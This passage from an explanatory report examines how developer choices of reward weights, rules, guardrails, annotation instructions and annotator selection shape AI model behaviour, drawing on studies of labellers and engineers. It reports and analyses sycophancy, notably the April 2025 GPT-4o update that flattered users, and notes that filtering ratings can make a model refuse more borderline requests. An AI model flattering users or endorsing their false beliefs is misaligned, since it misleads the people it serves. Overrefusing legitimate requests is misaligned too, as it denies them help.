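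1 / (1 + e^(b − a)).

Equal scores mean even odds, and if A scores 1 point higher, the predicted probability that people choose A is about 73%. Training adjusts the scores until the predictions fit the choices people made, but the formula doesn't record why they made them. If people tend to choose answers that agree with them, agreement earns a higher score, and the model learns sycophancy, which the paper defines as endorsing a false belief that the user's prompt reveals. *Sycophancy and the art of the model* (Lambert, 2025) cites the researcher John Schulman's view that sycophancy probably arises when the person who wrote a prompt also judges the answers. The choice of who judges affects what the model learns, even if it seems like a matter of convenience.

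Developers usually combine several signals, so they must decide how much each one counts. Suppose a user shows a chatbot a weak business plan. A candid answer scores 0.8 on quality and 0.4 on user approval, and a flattering one scores 0.6 and 0.9. If approval has weight w and quality has weight 1 − w, the total rewards are:

Candid: 0.8(1 − w) + 0.4w = 0.8 − 0.4w

Flattering: 0.6(1 − w) + 0.9w = 0.6 + 0.3w

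The candid and flattering answers score equally when 0.2 = 0.7w, where w is the weight on approval, so the flattering answer scores higher once w exceeds 2/7, or about 0.29. The candid answer scores 0.72 to the flattering answer's 0.66 at w = 0.2, and 0.60 to its 0.75 at w = 0.5. Approval decides the result at equal weights because the two answers differ by 0.5 in approval and only 0.2 in quality, which an engineer who chose equal weights to treat the two equally might not expect.

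An engineer can also make training favour flattery without changing the weight on quality. Suppose quality is the only signal, with a weight of 1, and the engineer adds approval with a weight of 0.5. Approval then has a third of the total weight, which is above the 2/7 threshold where training starts to favour flattery.

### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

On 24 and 25 April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then the default model in ChatGPT, and users quickly complained that it flattered them. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the update combined several changes that had each looked beneficial alone, including better use of memory and fresher data. It also added a reward signal based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT. OpenAI believes that together the changes weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

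Before release, OpenAI's automated tests of the model's behaviour and of skills such as maths and coding generally looked good. OpenAI also ran A/B tests, which compare the reactions of a small number of users given the new version with those of people using the old one, and users seemed to like the new model. Safety tests could block a launch, but they dealt mostly with direct harm by malicious users. OpenAI used tests for deception and invented facts mainly to track progress. No launch test measured sycophancy, although OpenAI's written rules for its models already discouraged it.

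Staff also hold long conversations with each new model, which OpenAI calls "vibe checks". Some of these testers said the model felt slightly off. OpenAI had to weigh a few people's impressions against good test results, and it launched the update. On Sunday 27 April it changed the model's standing instructions, and on Monday it began restoring an earlier version, which took about a day. OpenAI now considers the launch "the wrong call".

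Hill and Valentino-DeVries (2025) interviewed more than 40 current and former OpenAI employees for their New York Times report, *What OpenAI Did When ChatGPT Users Lost Touch With Reality*. OpenAI wrote that its testers had not explicitly flagged sycophancy, but three employees told the reporters that the team responsible for ChatGPT's tone had set up a Slack channel to discuss it. Four said that users were more likely to return daily to the new version, and the rate of return had become an important measure of success. On this point, OpenAI wrote only that it had examined "usage patterns."

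Lambert rejects the idea that OpenAI made the model sycophantic on purpose. He writes that people who train model behaviour at the leading labs are not thinking about user retention, and that researchers and engineers tend to trust measurements over gut feelings. The employees' account could also be true, because the people who train a model may not be the ones who decide whether to launch it.

The rollback also involved a value decision. According to Hill and Valentino-DeVries, the March version that OpenAI restored was also too sycophantic, but OpenAI did not want to go back further and lose that version's improvements in maths, science and coding. GPT-5, which replaced GPT-4o as the default in August 2025, was less likely to validate users, and OpenAI removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT in February 2026.

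OpenAI promised to add tests for sycophancy and to treat behavioural problems, including those of personality and deception, as reasons to block a launch, even when the only evidence was a proxy measure or a tester's judgement. It also planned to let some volunteers try certain models early and to explain small updates publicly. The following month it released a version of another model, o4-mini, and again discovered a problem only afterwards. It withdrew that version within a week because automated monitoring had detected more content flags, according to OpenAI's *Model Release Notes*.

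OpenAI describes the testers as experienced model designers who rely partly on "judgment and taste", and mentions no training in ethics. An ethicist might have been most useful before training, by asking whether a thumbs-up shows that an answer helped someone or only that they enjoyed it. Philosophers have long distinguished giving people what they want from doing them good, and the difference matters here when a user seeks approval for a delusion or a reckless decision. An ethicist might also have pointed out that a good average in an A/B test can hide serious harm to a few people, and raised Rudner's question of how sure one must be before acting by asking the company to decide in advance how much evidence of harm would stop the launch.

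A psychologist or a thoughtful engineer could have raised the same points. When the launch was decided, an ethicist's worry would have been one more subjective impression weighed against good numbers. The designers had already noticed that something was wrong but could not stop the release, and an ethicist without that power would probably have done no better.

### Where refusals begin

During post-training, developers teach a model to refuse some requests. Many also add guardrails, separate models that check prompts and answers and block those they classify as unsafe. Stranisci and colleagues gave the same sentences to three guardrails and measured agreement between each pair on a scale where 0 is the level expected by chance and 1 is perfect. MD-Judge, a guardrail from academic research, and Alibaba's Qwen3Guard scored 0.60 with each other. Meta's Llama Guard agreed less with both, scoring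 0.34 with MD-Judge and 0.30 with Qwen3Guard.

The guardrails differ partly because their developers had different ideas of harm. Llama Guard's categories come from Meta's usage policy. Of the sentences it classified as unsafe that no text filter had flagged, 68.6% were classified that way because of intellectual property or privacy. Qwen3Guard has a category for politically sensitive topics, which accounted for 22.8% of its verdicts on such sentences. A small company that installs a ready-made guardrail adopts its developer's priorities, perhaps without reading them. However, these figures are based on isolated sentences from the web, so they do not measure how often the guardrails would block real users' questions.

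OpenAI's Model Spec, first published in 2024, describes how the company's models should behave and includes many of its decisions about refusals. Other companies have comparable documents, such as Anthropic's constitution and Meta's chatbot rules. OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) explains that the Model Spec contains hard rules, which users and developers cannot override, and defaults, which they can. For example, a model should refuse to help make a bomb whatever the user says. By default it should also avoid abuse, but a user can ask for a comic roast.

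In one Model Spec example, a user asks for a business plan for a tobacco company. The model should write the plan, and first asking the user to justify the business counts as a violation. Many people would disagree because tobacco kills its customers. Without the rule, the model's answer would depend on what its training examples and rewards happened to favour, possibly without anyone having considered the question. The written rule makes the choice intentional and gives critics a stated position to dispute.

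### Who writes the Model Spec

Anyone at OpenAI can propose changes to the Model Spec, and dozens of employees have contributed text. Staff from many departments approve the final version. OpenAI lists research, engineering, product, safety, policy, legal and communications among the contributors, but not ethics. It reports that people can often agree once they write down a trade-off precisely.

The public has had some influence on OpenAI's Model Spec. OpenAI used feedback on the first version when it wrote the second, published in February 2025, and was running pilot studies with about 1,000 people at the time. For OpenAI's *Collective alignment* (2025), about 1,000 people in 19 countries each ranked four possible answers to a series of prompts. A model ranked the same answers according to the Model Spec, and people agreed with the model's rankings about 80% of the time. Disagreements clustered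 around political content, sexual or graphic content, and criticism of pseudoscience and conspiracy theories.

OpenAI adopted some of the resulting proposals, postponed others and rejected the rest for reasons of principle or practicality. The September 2025 version clarified wording in the sections on safety limits and truth-seeking, among other changes. Participants had limited influence. OpenAI chose the prompts, and everyone had to read English. Participants judged sample answers without reading the Model Spec, and nobody asked them whether the final changes reflected their views. The model that applied the rules had been trained on human preference data, which may have raised the level of agreement. OpenAI acknowledges all these limits.

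Public incidents may have changed the document more. In October 2025, after reports of users becoming delusional during long conversations with ChatGPT, OpenAI added guidance on delusions and mania and a section discouraging emotional reliance on the model. It added rules for users under 18 in December and revised its guidance on teenagers' relationships with chatbots in August 2026.

OpenAI's published principles leave much to judgement. Under its Model Spec, a model acting on a user's behalf should avoid irreversible steps and unpleasant surprises, but also finish the task efficiently. The document has no formula for balancing these aims. OpenAI has also committed to training models for users' benefit and not for revenue or "non-beneficial time-on-site", so someone must decide when time spent with a chatbot is beneficial. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that in October 2025, a memo to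 staff set a goal of raising daily users by 5% before the end of the year. The number of daily users could rise because people found ChatGPT helpful or because they had become attached to it, and the count doesn't show which.

The Model Spec also leaves out training details, including the weights on reward signals, so the April 2025 update could make the model sycophantic even though the rules discouraged it. OpenAI says its models still do not fully follow the document, because training can lag behind the text, teach something unintended or miss unusual situations. In March 2026 it published tests covering as many of the rules as possible, which let outsiders check part of the gap between the rules and the models' behavior.

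### Mental health experts draft the rules

Developers write most rules of this kind themselves, but OpenAI has also asked specialists for help. For *PolicyPad*, Feng, Kuo and colleagues (2025) observed 19 online workshops held between January and April 2024. In these workshops, nine US mental health experts drafted rules for how a model should answer people in distress. Eight had doctorates in clinical psychology and one had a master's degree. The experts sorted examples of users' questions into categories, then proposed, merged and voted on rules. OpenAI researchers or their collaborators set each agenda.

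Realistic conversations helped the experts most. They prompted suggestions that engineers would not have got from a general instruction to be supportive. After reading one about a user with dark thoughts, an expert said the model should ask how severe the thoughts were, how long they had lasted and what support the person had. Another suggested asking users to rate how safe they felt from 0 to 10. A third wanted the model to ask what a person could afford before recommending a therapist.

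The experts had no model that followed their draft rules, so they could not see what the rules did. They wrote one rule to stop the model from playing down a user's feelings. Playing down feelings can help in therapy, but the experts thought a model would struggle to do it well. They never found out whether the rule worked. One of them warned that a sensible-looking rule "may have an unanticipated consequence you don't realize". They also spent much of their time on wording, which the organisers thought someone could tidy up later.

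Feng and colleagues responded by building PolicyPad, a shared editor that lets people change a rule and immediately see how a model answers under it. They tested it with 22 experts in mental health and law, working in eight groups. Compared with a simpler tool, PolicyPad helped the groups write rules that were more novel when judged against existing documents such as the Model Spec, including more specific guidance on when a model should refer someone to a human professional. Novel rules are not necessarily better, and the researchers did not test the rules on patients or clients. The model also received the rules as instructions, and it might behave differently if it were trained on them.

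The workshops took place before the GPT-4o episode. OpenAI has continued to consult clinicians since then, and according to its release notes, mental health experts guided an October 2025 update to how GPT-5 responds to people in distress. Clinicians know what tends to help a patient, which differs from what an ethicist knows. For example, whether a chatbot should ask a stranger about suicide depends on both clinical evidence and views about privacy and respect.

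### How product teams judge a language model

Most companies that use language models build products on models trained by OpenAI, Google and others, and must decide for themselves whether the result is good enough. Van der Maden, Sadek and colleagues (2026), in *Results-Actionability Gap*, interviewed 19 practitioners about this decision between February and May 2025. The practitioners' products included a tool for summarising clinical conversations, a legal research system and a creative writing assistant.

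Twelve of the 19 used vibe checks. Some called these a gut feeling, but others were systematic. The designer of the writing assistant, for example, ran the same kind of prompt for different fictional characters, read the answers aloud and scored each one in a spreadsheet. Public benchmarks were less helpful, and one engineer described them as "bordering on useless" for his product. Van der Maden and colleagues argue that informal checks are a reasonable response to unpredictable software, and that researchers should help teams make them more systematic rather than try to replace them. The GPT-4o case supports this, since the vibe check was the only test that caught the problem.

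Seventeen practitioners collected feedback from users, often with thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons, and several doubted its value. One who worked on legal research said an answer could go wrong in very specific ways, and a thumbs-down did not show which. Practitioners and users could also disagree about what was a fault. In one session, the system did something only roughly related to a request, and technical staff saw a bug while the user was delighted.

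Some harms go unmeasured because nobody knows how to fix them. Between June and August 2024, Harvey, Sheng and colleagues interviewed 12 practitioners for *Understanding and Meeting Practitioner Needs When Measuring Representational Harms* (2025). The practitioners tested language models for representational harms, such as demeaning a social group or failing to recognise that it exists. All of them had found public tests they could not use, usually because the tests did not suit their product or did not measure what they were supposed to. Several gave low priority to measuring a harm if they had no clear way to reduce it. This saves a busy team time, but it leaves managers without figures for some of the problems that are hardest to fix.

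Someone also has to decide which scores are acceptable. One of Harvey's participants said that a test leaves you with a number, and then you have to ask "when will this number become problematic?" Practitioners in the 2025 interviews could often show that a product was failing but not whether the fault lay in their instructions, the documents the system retrieved or the underlying model. If the fault was in the model, most of them could not retrain it because it belonged to another company.

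## How do labelling instructions carry values into a model?

Engineers rarely label large amounts of training data themselves. They write instructions that set out the labels, and usually pay a vendor to find people to apply them. The vendor may be an annotation company with offices and managers, or an online platform that pays by the task. Reviewers check the labels, then the engineers discard some, combine the rest and train a model on them. All these people can affect what the model learns to treat as correct, harmful or helpful, but the person who writes the instructions has the most influence.

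An engineer at a German computer vision company, interviewed for *The Data-Production Dispositif* (Miceli and Posada, 2022), said his team starts by working out what the client wants and translating it into labels. He defined noise as "what doesn't fit your guidelines," which would include any label an annotator chose because they thought the guidelines were wrong.

### Image labelling in Sofia and Buenos Aires

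Miceli, Schuessler and Yang (2020), in *Between Subjectivity and Imposition*, studied two annotation companies in June and July 2019. The one in Buenos Aires employed about 200 data workers, mainly young people from very poor neighbourhoods, at the legal minimum wage of $1.70 an hour. The one in Sofia had about 60 freelancers, who were refugees and migrants from the Middle East, and paid them by the picture. The researchers observed the work for several weeks and conducted 24 interviews, including some with managers of annotation companies in Iraq, Kenya and India and with staff at a computer vision company in Berlin.

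In one project, a client emailed the Sofia company instructions for labelling photographs to train facial recognition for mobile phones. Annotators had to draw a box around each face, then record the person's sex, age band and ethnicity. The ethnicities were Caucasian, Chinese, Indian, Japanese, Korean, Latino and "Afroamerican", which left no label for people from the Middle East, such as the annotators themselves. The annotator who managed the project was surprised when the researcher asked how he could tell that a woman was over 65. He zoomed in on the skin around her eyes and said everything was clear. Nobody on his team had raised a question about the labels.

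Miceli and colleagues found this attitude in most projects. Annotators generally called the labels self-evident and seldom saw them as arbitrary. When unsure, they asked a superior more often than they consulted each other. In Buenos Aires, a question could pass from the annotator to a reviewer, a team leader, a quality analyst and then the client, who made the final decision. Managers at both companies defined quality as doing what the client expected.

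The annotators tried to follow the client's wishes even when the client had not stated them. A company considering hiring the Buenos Aires firm asked it to count and classify vehicles at a petrol station, and let the annotators choose the categories. They started with cars, buses, trucks, motorcycles and vans, then wondered whether an SUV was a car and whether ambulances needed their own category. The quality analyst said they tried to guess what the client "would value the most".

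The study is good evidence that clients decided what the labels meant, but weaker evidence of what annotators privately thought. Many annotators in Sofia spoke limited English, so some oversimplified their answers. The company's founder had proposed whom to interview, and some annotators may have hesitated to criticise a client to a visitor.

Uniform labels can also be useful, because a model can't learn a category reliably if every annotator defines it differently. One platform taught its workers that a self-driving car might make a terrible mistake if they labelled a police car as an ordinary car. The argument for uniform labels is less convincing for race or hate speech, where the client imposes one definition even though informed people disagree about the right one.

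### Categories written for another country

Miceli and Posada collected 210 instruction documents and did 55 interviews between 2019 and 2021, mostly with workers on three platforms in Venezuela and at a company in Buenos Aires. Some of the interviews also appear in the 2020 study, so the two studies are not fully independent.

One task required workers to sort faces into White, African American, Latinx or Hispanic, Asian, Indian and Ambiguous. These US categories made little sense to many of the Latin American workers. A worker who labelled hate speech said the client would not count a sentence like "kick the latinos out" as hateful, although a Latino would read it differently. In another task, the client told workers not to classify an antisemitic image as racist. A moderation model trained on such labels would learn to let similar posts through.

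Many of the definitions of hate speech covered only groups that US law protects, which left out people who face discrimination because of caste or poverty. Miceli and Posada think clients were trying to reduce their legal risk.

Clients also overlooked some cases when writing instructions. One set of instructions for labelling street scenes originally covered pedestrians who were sitting down but not people who sleep in the street. The client later added a label for people lying on benches or on the ground. Annotators usually could not fix such gaps themselves, because most of the software offered a fixed menu of labels.

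This fieldwork is at least five years old, and the people who write instructions are not always so separate from those who follow them. For *Data Annotation as Measurement* (2026), researchers interviewed ten people in November and December 2025. All ten had worked as annotators, and nine had also managed annotation.

### Choosing the annotators

Whoever hires the annotators also influences the labels. For *A hunt for the Snark*, Kapania, Taylor and Wang (2023) interviewed 16 AI practitioners and surveyed 44. The practitioners had thoughtful views on why annotators should be diverse, but rarely planned their datasets to achieve that diversity. They blamed practical barriers, including their limited view of the hiring process. Deng and colleagues cite work by Kapania and colleagues as a sign of growing awareness, but greater awareness does not necessarily change whom practitioners hire.

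Some barriers are hard to remove. In *A Taxonomy of Challenges to Curating Fair Datasets* (2024), one person who builds datasets pointed out that asking annotators about parts of their personal lives might be illegal in some countries. Another had trouble finding medical experts to label radiology data, even at $75 or $100 an hour.

The benefit of a more varied group depends on how much its members' judgements differ. In *PluriHarms* (Li, Mire and colleagues, 2026), 100 people each rated the same 150 requests to an AI system from 0 (completely benign) to 100 (as harmful as possible). Ratings tended to be higher among people who had encountered more abuse online, and lower among men, liberals and people with more education. But personal traits explained only about 2% of the variation in ratings, or 7% when the analysis allowed for combinations of traits, while features of the requests explained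 about 27%.

A more varied group might therefore change the average rating only modestly, mostly on borderline requests, where people disagreed most. Race, income and religion did not predict ratings on their own, so a team that recruits by those categories alone could miss the differences that affect ratings. Ratings may differ more between countries than among people on one recruitment website. Munir, Mah and colleagues (2026) cite research linking annotators' cultural identity and sensitivity to harm with how they label toxic language and moral questions.

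### Whose judgement does a label record?

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) is the kind of post-training in which a reward model learns from people's judgements. An annotator who compares two chatbot answers could be guessing what the company wants, reporting what they know or helping to decide how the chatbot should behave. *Three Models of RLHF Annotation* (Coyne, 2026) calls these roles extension, evidence and authority.

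Annotators can serve as an extension of the designers, as a source of evidence, or as an authority, and each role calls for a different way of collecting labels. As an extension, annotators apply the designers' judgement to cases the designers have no time for, so the designers can overrule any label they dislike. As a source of evidence, annotators know something the designers may not, such as whether a dose is safe or what their community finds offensive, which gives the designers a reason to change their minds. As an authority, annotators have a right to decide because they represent the wider population, so the designers should accept their labels even when they disagree.

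| | Extension | Evidence | Authority |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who should annotate | People who judge as the designers would | Experts, for facts; a representative group, for a community's views | A random, representative group |
| What to ask | Which answer best fits company policy? | Is this true, or would your community find it offensive? | Should the system be able to give this answer? |
| How to check the labels | Compare them with the designers' own | Compare annotators with each other, but only on facts | Do not test for agreement |
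| What disagreement means | Error | Error about facts, or a real division in the community | A dispute to settle fairly, for example by majority vote |

OpenAI's InstructGPT, a 2022 language model trained to follow instructions, is a clear case of designers extending their own preferences to a model through labellers. The designers wrote that they were aligning it to "our preferences, as the researchers designing this study", and indirectly to OpenAI's. They wrote the labelling instructions and answered questions about difficult cases in a shared chat room. According to Coyne, they compared job applicants' rankings of answers with their own and generally rejected those who agreed with them less than 75% of the time. They also scored the applicants' own answers to sensitive requests.

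Lodoen and Orchard (2025), in *Ethics and Persuasion in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, say instead that OpenAI chose annotators who agreed with each other 76% of the time. Those annotators could still disagree with the researchers, so the two tests could select different people. Coyne's account fits the designers' own statement better. Lodoen and Orchard also report that about half of OpenAI's annotators were Filipino or Bangladeshi. If the researchers chose annotators who agreed with them, that mix of nationalities would have added less variety of opinion than it seems to.

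InstructGPT's designers were at least open about whose preferences the model would learn. Extension also keeps responsibility with the company, which can't blame its annotators for a harmful answer. But it lets a few researchers decide how a system treats everyone who uses it, which Coyne says risks elitism and paternalism.

In 2022, Anthropic's researchers mostly let annotators interpret "helpful" and "harmless" as they saw fit. They chose annotators for the sophistication and variety of their conversations with the model, not for their agreement with anyone. Coyne classifies this as evidence. But the researchers also discussed hard cases with annotators on Slack, which reintroduced some of the researchers' own judgement.

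Instructions often leave the annotator's role unclear. OpenAI told InstructGPT's annotators to ensure that answers were "helpful, truthful, and harmless", but did not make clear whose standard to use. Coyne suggests that vague instructions may partly explain why annotators often disagree, though this still needs testing.

Miceli and Posada found a contradiction in one set of instructions, which began "We value your individual opinion" and ended with a warning that people who gave low-quality responses would be banned and not paid. An annotator who needs the money has good reason to give the answer the client seems to want. The client may then mistake those answers for independent opinions.

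The wording of a question can also affect how people label. In experiments for *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF* (Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues, 2025), people compared short routes in a driving game. Each move lost a point, a coin earned a point and reaching the goal earned 50. People can judge a route by the points it has collected so far or by how good its decisions are, such as heading for the goal. Training people to use one of these standards made their choices follow it closely. In some settings, rewording the question also had a significant effect, although the points stayed the same. The effect could be larger or smaller when people judge conversations with a chatbot, which are much more complex than a game with fixed points.

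Coyne recommends splitting annotation into separate questions. A company could have annotators extend its own judgement about its chatbot's tone, ask qualified people about medication doses, survey a community about offensive language, and let a representative group decide whether the chatbot should take a position on a political controversy. This would make it clearer whose judgement each label records. But someone still has to decide which kind each question is. Coyne also leaves open how much each answer should count when answers conflict, a problem with any mix of reward signals.

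### Expert annotators and AI-generated feedback

Expert labellers are better at checking facts. A pharmacist can tell whether a chatbot has given the right dose, but this knowledge does not settle whether the best answer states the dose plainly, adds a warning or refuses to help. If the instructions are to rate cautious answers higher, the pharmacist's labels will teach the model to be cautious. OpenAI has let specialists influence the instructions themselves. For example, mental health experts drafted rules for answering people in distress.

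Developers also replace some annotators with a language model that ranks the answers. Coyne cites early research in which this worked about as well as human feedback or better, at much lower cost. In a version called constitutional AI, people write a set of principles and a model applies them. The designers' values enter through these principles, and the designers have more control than they would with human annotators, who can misread or question an instruction. The model's interpretation of a word like "harmful" comes largely from its training text, and therefore partly from whoever filtered that text.

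In Constitutional AI, developers usually choose the principles, though in a variant called Collective Constitutional AI, a representative group from outside the company chooses them. Coyne found that technical reports often give only partial reasons for how developers selected and instructed annotators, and sometimes give none, so outsiders may not be able to tell whose judgement a model has learned.

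### Cleaning the ratings

Before training a reward model, engineers often remove annotators whose ratings look unreliable. *Position* (Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues, 2026) gives examples of the inconsistency that leads them to do this. In PRISM, a public dataset of ratings of chatbot answers, one person rated the same reply to "Hello" as 10, 50 and 100 at different times. In the PluriHarms ratings, someone gave 100 to one request for help overriding a nuclear reactor's safety controls and 0 to another that differed only in wording. Across three such pairs of requests with the same meaning, the same person's ratings of a pair differed by more than 30 points 16.7% of the time.

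Ghafouri and colleagues then split the PluriHarms annotators into halves by how consistent their ratings were. They report that removing the less consistent half reversed the majority's judgement of harm for 18.6% of requests and moved average ratings by 13.2 points out of 100.

Their appendix suggests smaller effects. The researchers repeatedly drew five annotators and counted a rating above 50 as a vote that the request was harmful. The majority reversed for 17 of the 150 requests (11.3%) when they used only the consistent half, and for 11 (7.3%) when they used only the inconsistent half. The 18.6% appears to be the sum of these percentages. The 13.2 points is the gap between the average ratings of the two halves, so removing the lower-rating half would raise the overall average by only about 6.6 points.

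Even so, removing the less consistent annotators' ratings is a value decision, because those annotators also tended to see less harm. A model trained without their ratings would probably refuse more borderline requests. That could protect people whom an answer might hurt, but it could also deny help to people with a good reason to ask. An engineer who thinks only about data quality makes this choice implicitly.

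The researchers' measure of consistency also favours annotators who react to a request's topic over those who judge its details. They grouped requests by theme, such as self-harm or privacy, and compared how much each person's ratings varied within a theme with how much they varied across random sets of that person's ratings. But requests on one theme can differ greatly in how dangerous they are. Suppose one annotator gives 10 to a question about preventing self-harm and 90 to a request for methods, while another gives both 90. The first has drawn a sensible distinction but could score as less consistent. Removing "inconsistent" people may therefore remove some who judge requests by their details.

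The usual defence of cleaning is that it removes noise. Three conflicting ratings of the same greeting reveal little about anyone's values, and a careless rating can decide the result when only five people vote. Engineers can also use statistical models to give unreliable annotators less weight instead of discarding them. Ghafouri and colleagues accept that such models could help, but reply that errors leaning in one direction do not cancel out. They also found inconsistencies among people who had passed attention checks, so carelessness probably does not explain all of them. They have not shown that removing or down-weighting these annotators produces a better reward model.

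A fairer test of reliability is to show labellers some items twice, which distinguishes those who answer at random from those with unusual but stable opinions. In an example from Ghafouri and colleagues, repeating 5% of the items adds $250 to a $5,000 project. Engineers could then check whether the labellers they plan to remove see more or less harm than the rest before making a final decision.

### How annotators can object

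Annotators at companies can escalate questions, but they mostly do so to find out what the client wants. A reviewer in Buenos Aires told Miceli and colleagues that she had once been sure of her interpretation until the client corrected it, and concluded that "I had been wrong all along". Miceli and Posada found that managers filtered workers' concerns, which hardly ever reached clients. The exception was the company's largest client, which drafted instructions jointly with project managers and team leaders. The company also sent clients monthly reports that included problems, but some clients never looked at them.

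Workers on the Venezuelan platforms could not send feedback to clients and risked a ban if they ignored the instructions. They earned about $20 a week on average, and put the national minimum wage at the time at about $1 a month. One woman with diabetes relied on this income to pay for insulin. Someone in her position had little reason to risk a ban by disputing a label.

Annotators who don't know what a dataset is for cannot object to its purpose. The man running a car-damage labelling project in Sofia had no information about the product. In *How We Made Data Workers' Inquiry*, Miceli later wrote that Syrian refugees she met in Bulgaria were labelling satellite images for drones and swarm technologies. In Buenos Aires, some workers were uneasy when a client wanted photographs of the workers' and their relatives' identity documents to train a system that detects fakes. Because of a confidentiality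 agreement, managers had to reassure them without revealing much about the client's plans.

Platform workers often turned to each other for help. They warned one another about faulty tasks that marked correct answers as wrong, and wrote Spanish guides to instructions that were available only in English or in poor translation. The guides helped people earn money and avoid bans. They also gave the workers who wrote them some influence over the labels, since other workers relied on their interpretation of what the client meant.

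Some researchers want a record of annotators' disagreements. For *Documenting Data Production Processes*, Miceli, Yang and colleagues (2022) worked with data workers in Bulgaria and Argentina, using 33 interviews and five design workshops. They propose documenting how people produced a dataset as well as what it contains. A dissertation featured by the Social Science Research Council argues that joint documentation could preserve dissent and let workers help shape instructions. An engineer could then see that annotators had disputed a category, but would not have to change it.

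Deng and colleagues report that several industry teams have tried improving communication between engineers and annotators and changing pay and mental health support. They do not report how often an annotator's objection has changed an instruction.

Workers can also make their objections public. Data Workers' Inquiry, a research project led by Miceli, pays data workers to investigate their own industry for two to four months. It recruits people who already belong to unions, workers' councils or similar groups, so it is less likely to include isolated platform workers, who have the fewest other ways to object.

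## What do engineers know about ethics, and what do they think is their job?

The engineers who choose targets, thresholds, rewards and labelling instructions are rarely ethicists, but many have taken some kind of ethics class. In recent interviews, most could name the usual ethical concerns about AI. They have had more trouble connecting those concerns with their own models, and some do not think that doing so is their job.

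### How many engineers have studied ethics?

In *Do I Have to Take This Class?*, Weichert, Kim and colleagues (2025) looked up the requirements of 250 computer science bachelor's degrees in 33 countries. They chose universities that rank highly for computer science, plus other US research universities. Of these degrees, 33% required a separate course on the ethics, law or social effects of computing, 20% offered one without requiring it, and 46% had none. Outside the US, 62% had none.

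Prestigious departments were less likely to require an ethics course. Among US universities ranked in the top 200, those that required one had an average rank of 120, while those that did not offer one averaged 65. If AI companies recruit mainly from the top departments, their engineers may have had less ethics teaching than other computer science graduates.

These figures leave out ethics taught within other courses, such as a class on bias in a machine learning course. Barkhuff and Zegura (2026), in *Mapping Required Ethics Education in Computer Science*, counted this teaching too. They found that 55% of a random sample of 100 US degrees, including some at small colleges that earlier studies had missed, required ethics in some form.

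*Cost-of-Ethics Crisis* (2026), a study of how US and Canadian computer science students look for jobs, reports a higher figure. Of the universities that more than one respondent attended, 56% required a separate ethics course, and all but one of the others taught ethics within other courses. The universities were not a random sample. The syllabuses the researchers read covered both professional conduct and the wider effects of technology, and several used past industry scandals as examples. Even so, the researchers concluded that the degrees did not seem to prepare students for ethical decisions at work, including whom to work for.

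Many engineers who recently graduated in the US have therefore had some ethics teaching. Engineers may be less likely to have had it if they studied in other countries, graduated years ago or came to AI from another subject. Degree requirements are also weak evidence of what people remember or use.

In *Ethical Knowledge, Challenges, and Institutional Strategies Among Medical AI Developers and Researchers*, Fantus, Li and colleagues report on two focus groups they held in 2024 with 13 people from five US academic institutions. They found participants through email lists, their own contacts and word of mouth, and more than half were graduate students or research assistants. Participants had learned about ethics mostly from published papers, reviewers, social media and mentors. One had studied ethics at medical school but "never paid attention during machine learning research" until journal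 reviewers raised the subject, and said of AI ethics, "I don't even know what the problems are". Several wanted a checklist, clearer guidelines or a bioethicist on the team.

In *Understanding Ethical Practices in AI*, Baldwin, Ghanavati and Wörsdörfer (2025) surveyed 414 people in 43 countries in August and September 2024, asking how familiar they were with principles such as fairness and transparency. They recruited respondents on Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in research, and on forums such as Reddit and LinkedIn. Product managers, researchers and the analysts who write a system's requirements generally reported more familiarity than others. Software testers and security and privacy staff reported less, except on data protection. This is worrying because testers are well placed to notice when a product works badly for some group of users.

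European respondents said they were less familiar than North Americans with most of the principles, but not with privacy or the EU's AI Act. Engineers may learn mainly about the principles the law makes them follow. But respondents rated their own familiarity, and someone who has only heard of fairness may feel more familiar with it than someone who has struggled to measure it. Earlier interview studies that Baldwin and colleagues cite found that most developers knew about ethical problems but had no formal training in handling them, and often relied on advice from coworkers.

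### Awareness and skill

Deng and colleagues, in their review of 161 studies, distinguish awareness of responsible AI from knowledge of how to do it. Responsible AI is the industry's usual name for work on fairness, transparency, privacy, safety and similar concerns. Practitioners are aware of it if they recognise that it exists and matters to their organisation, but they need particular skills to put it into practice.

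Engineers' awareness of AI ethics has risen. Studies published between 2019 and 2022 often found that developers had not considered fairness or explainability relevant to their work until researchers asked about it, and some thought their work raised no such issues. Participants in more recent studies usually recognise that these subjects are important, even if responsible AI is not part of their job. The practitioners whom Vaast interviewed twice described a general shift towards taking AI ethics seriously between 2020 and 2023. A larger share of practitioners considered fairness important in a 2024 survey than in a 2019 survey, although the two surveys recruited different kinds of people.

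More than 120 of the 161 papers report that practitioners, including some whose job is responsible AI, lack expertise or training. Interviewers found in 2021, 2022 and 2025 that people who wanted to use fairness software often did not understand how its metrics differed. For instance, they confused disparate impact, which compares the share of each group that a model selects, with equal opportunity, which compares the share of each group's qualified members that it selects.

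Suppose 100 men and 100 women apply for a job, and 50 of the men and 20 of the women are qualified. A model selects 80% of the qualified people in each group and nobody else, so it selects 40 men and 16 women. The model is perfectly fair under the equal opportunity metric but looks very unfair under disparate impact, because it selects women at only 0.4 times the rate of men. To choose between the metrics, an engineer has to answer an ethical question, which is whether the difference in qualifications justifies the difference in selection. It may not if women had less chance to obtain the qualification, or if the job does not really need it. An engineer who does not understand the formulas will not know that this question has come up.

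Other mistakes came from sensible intentions. In a 2022 study, participants tried to prevent bias against women by deleting the column that recorded sex, which can leave the bias in place and make it harder to measure. In a 2023 study, many practitioners ran every fairness metric in a toolkit, whether or not it suited their product, and then argued that their model was fair based on the metrics they had picked.

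An engineer would not learn how to avoid these mistakes in a typical philosophy course, or learn which metric is right for hiring in a statistics course. Deng and colleagues also found that people with backgrounds in ethics, law and design often struggled to turn principles into instructions that technical staff could follow. Generative AI has made both problems worse. A hiring model gives each applicant a score that engineers can compare across groups, but a chatbot can write almost anything, and it is often unclear which groups an answer affects.

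The figure of 120 papers is not a share of engineers. The papers date from 2019 onwards, so some of the ignorance they describe may have gone, but studies from 2024 and 2025 still report the same kinds of misunderstanding. Most of the papers are by academics, who may be quick to see a need for more education.

### Engineers who think harm is someone else's concern

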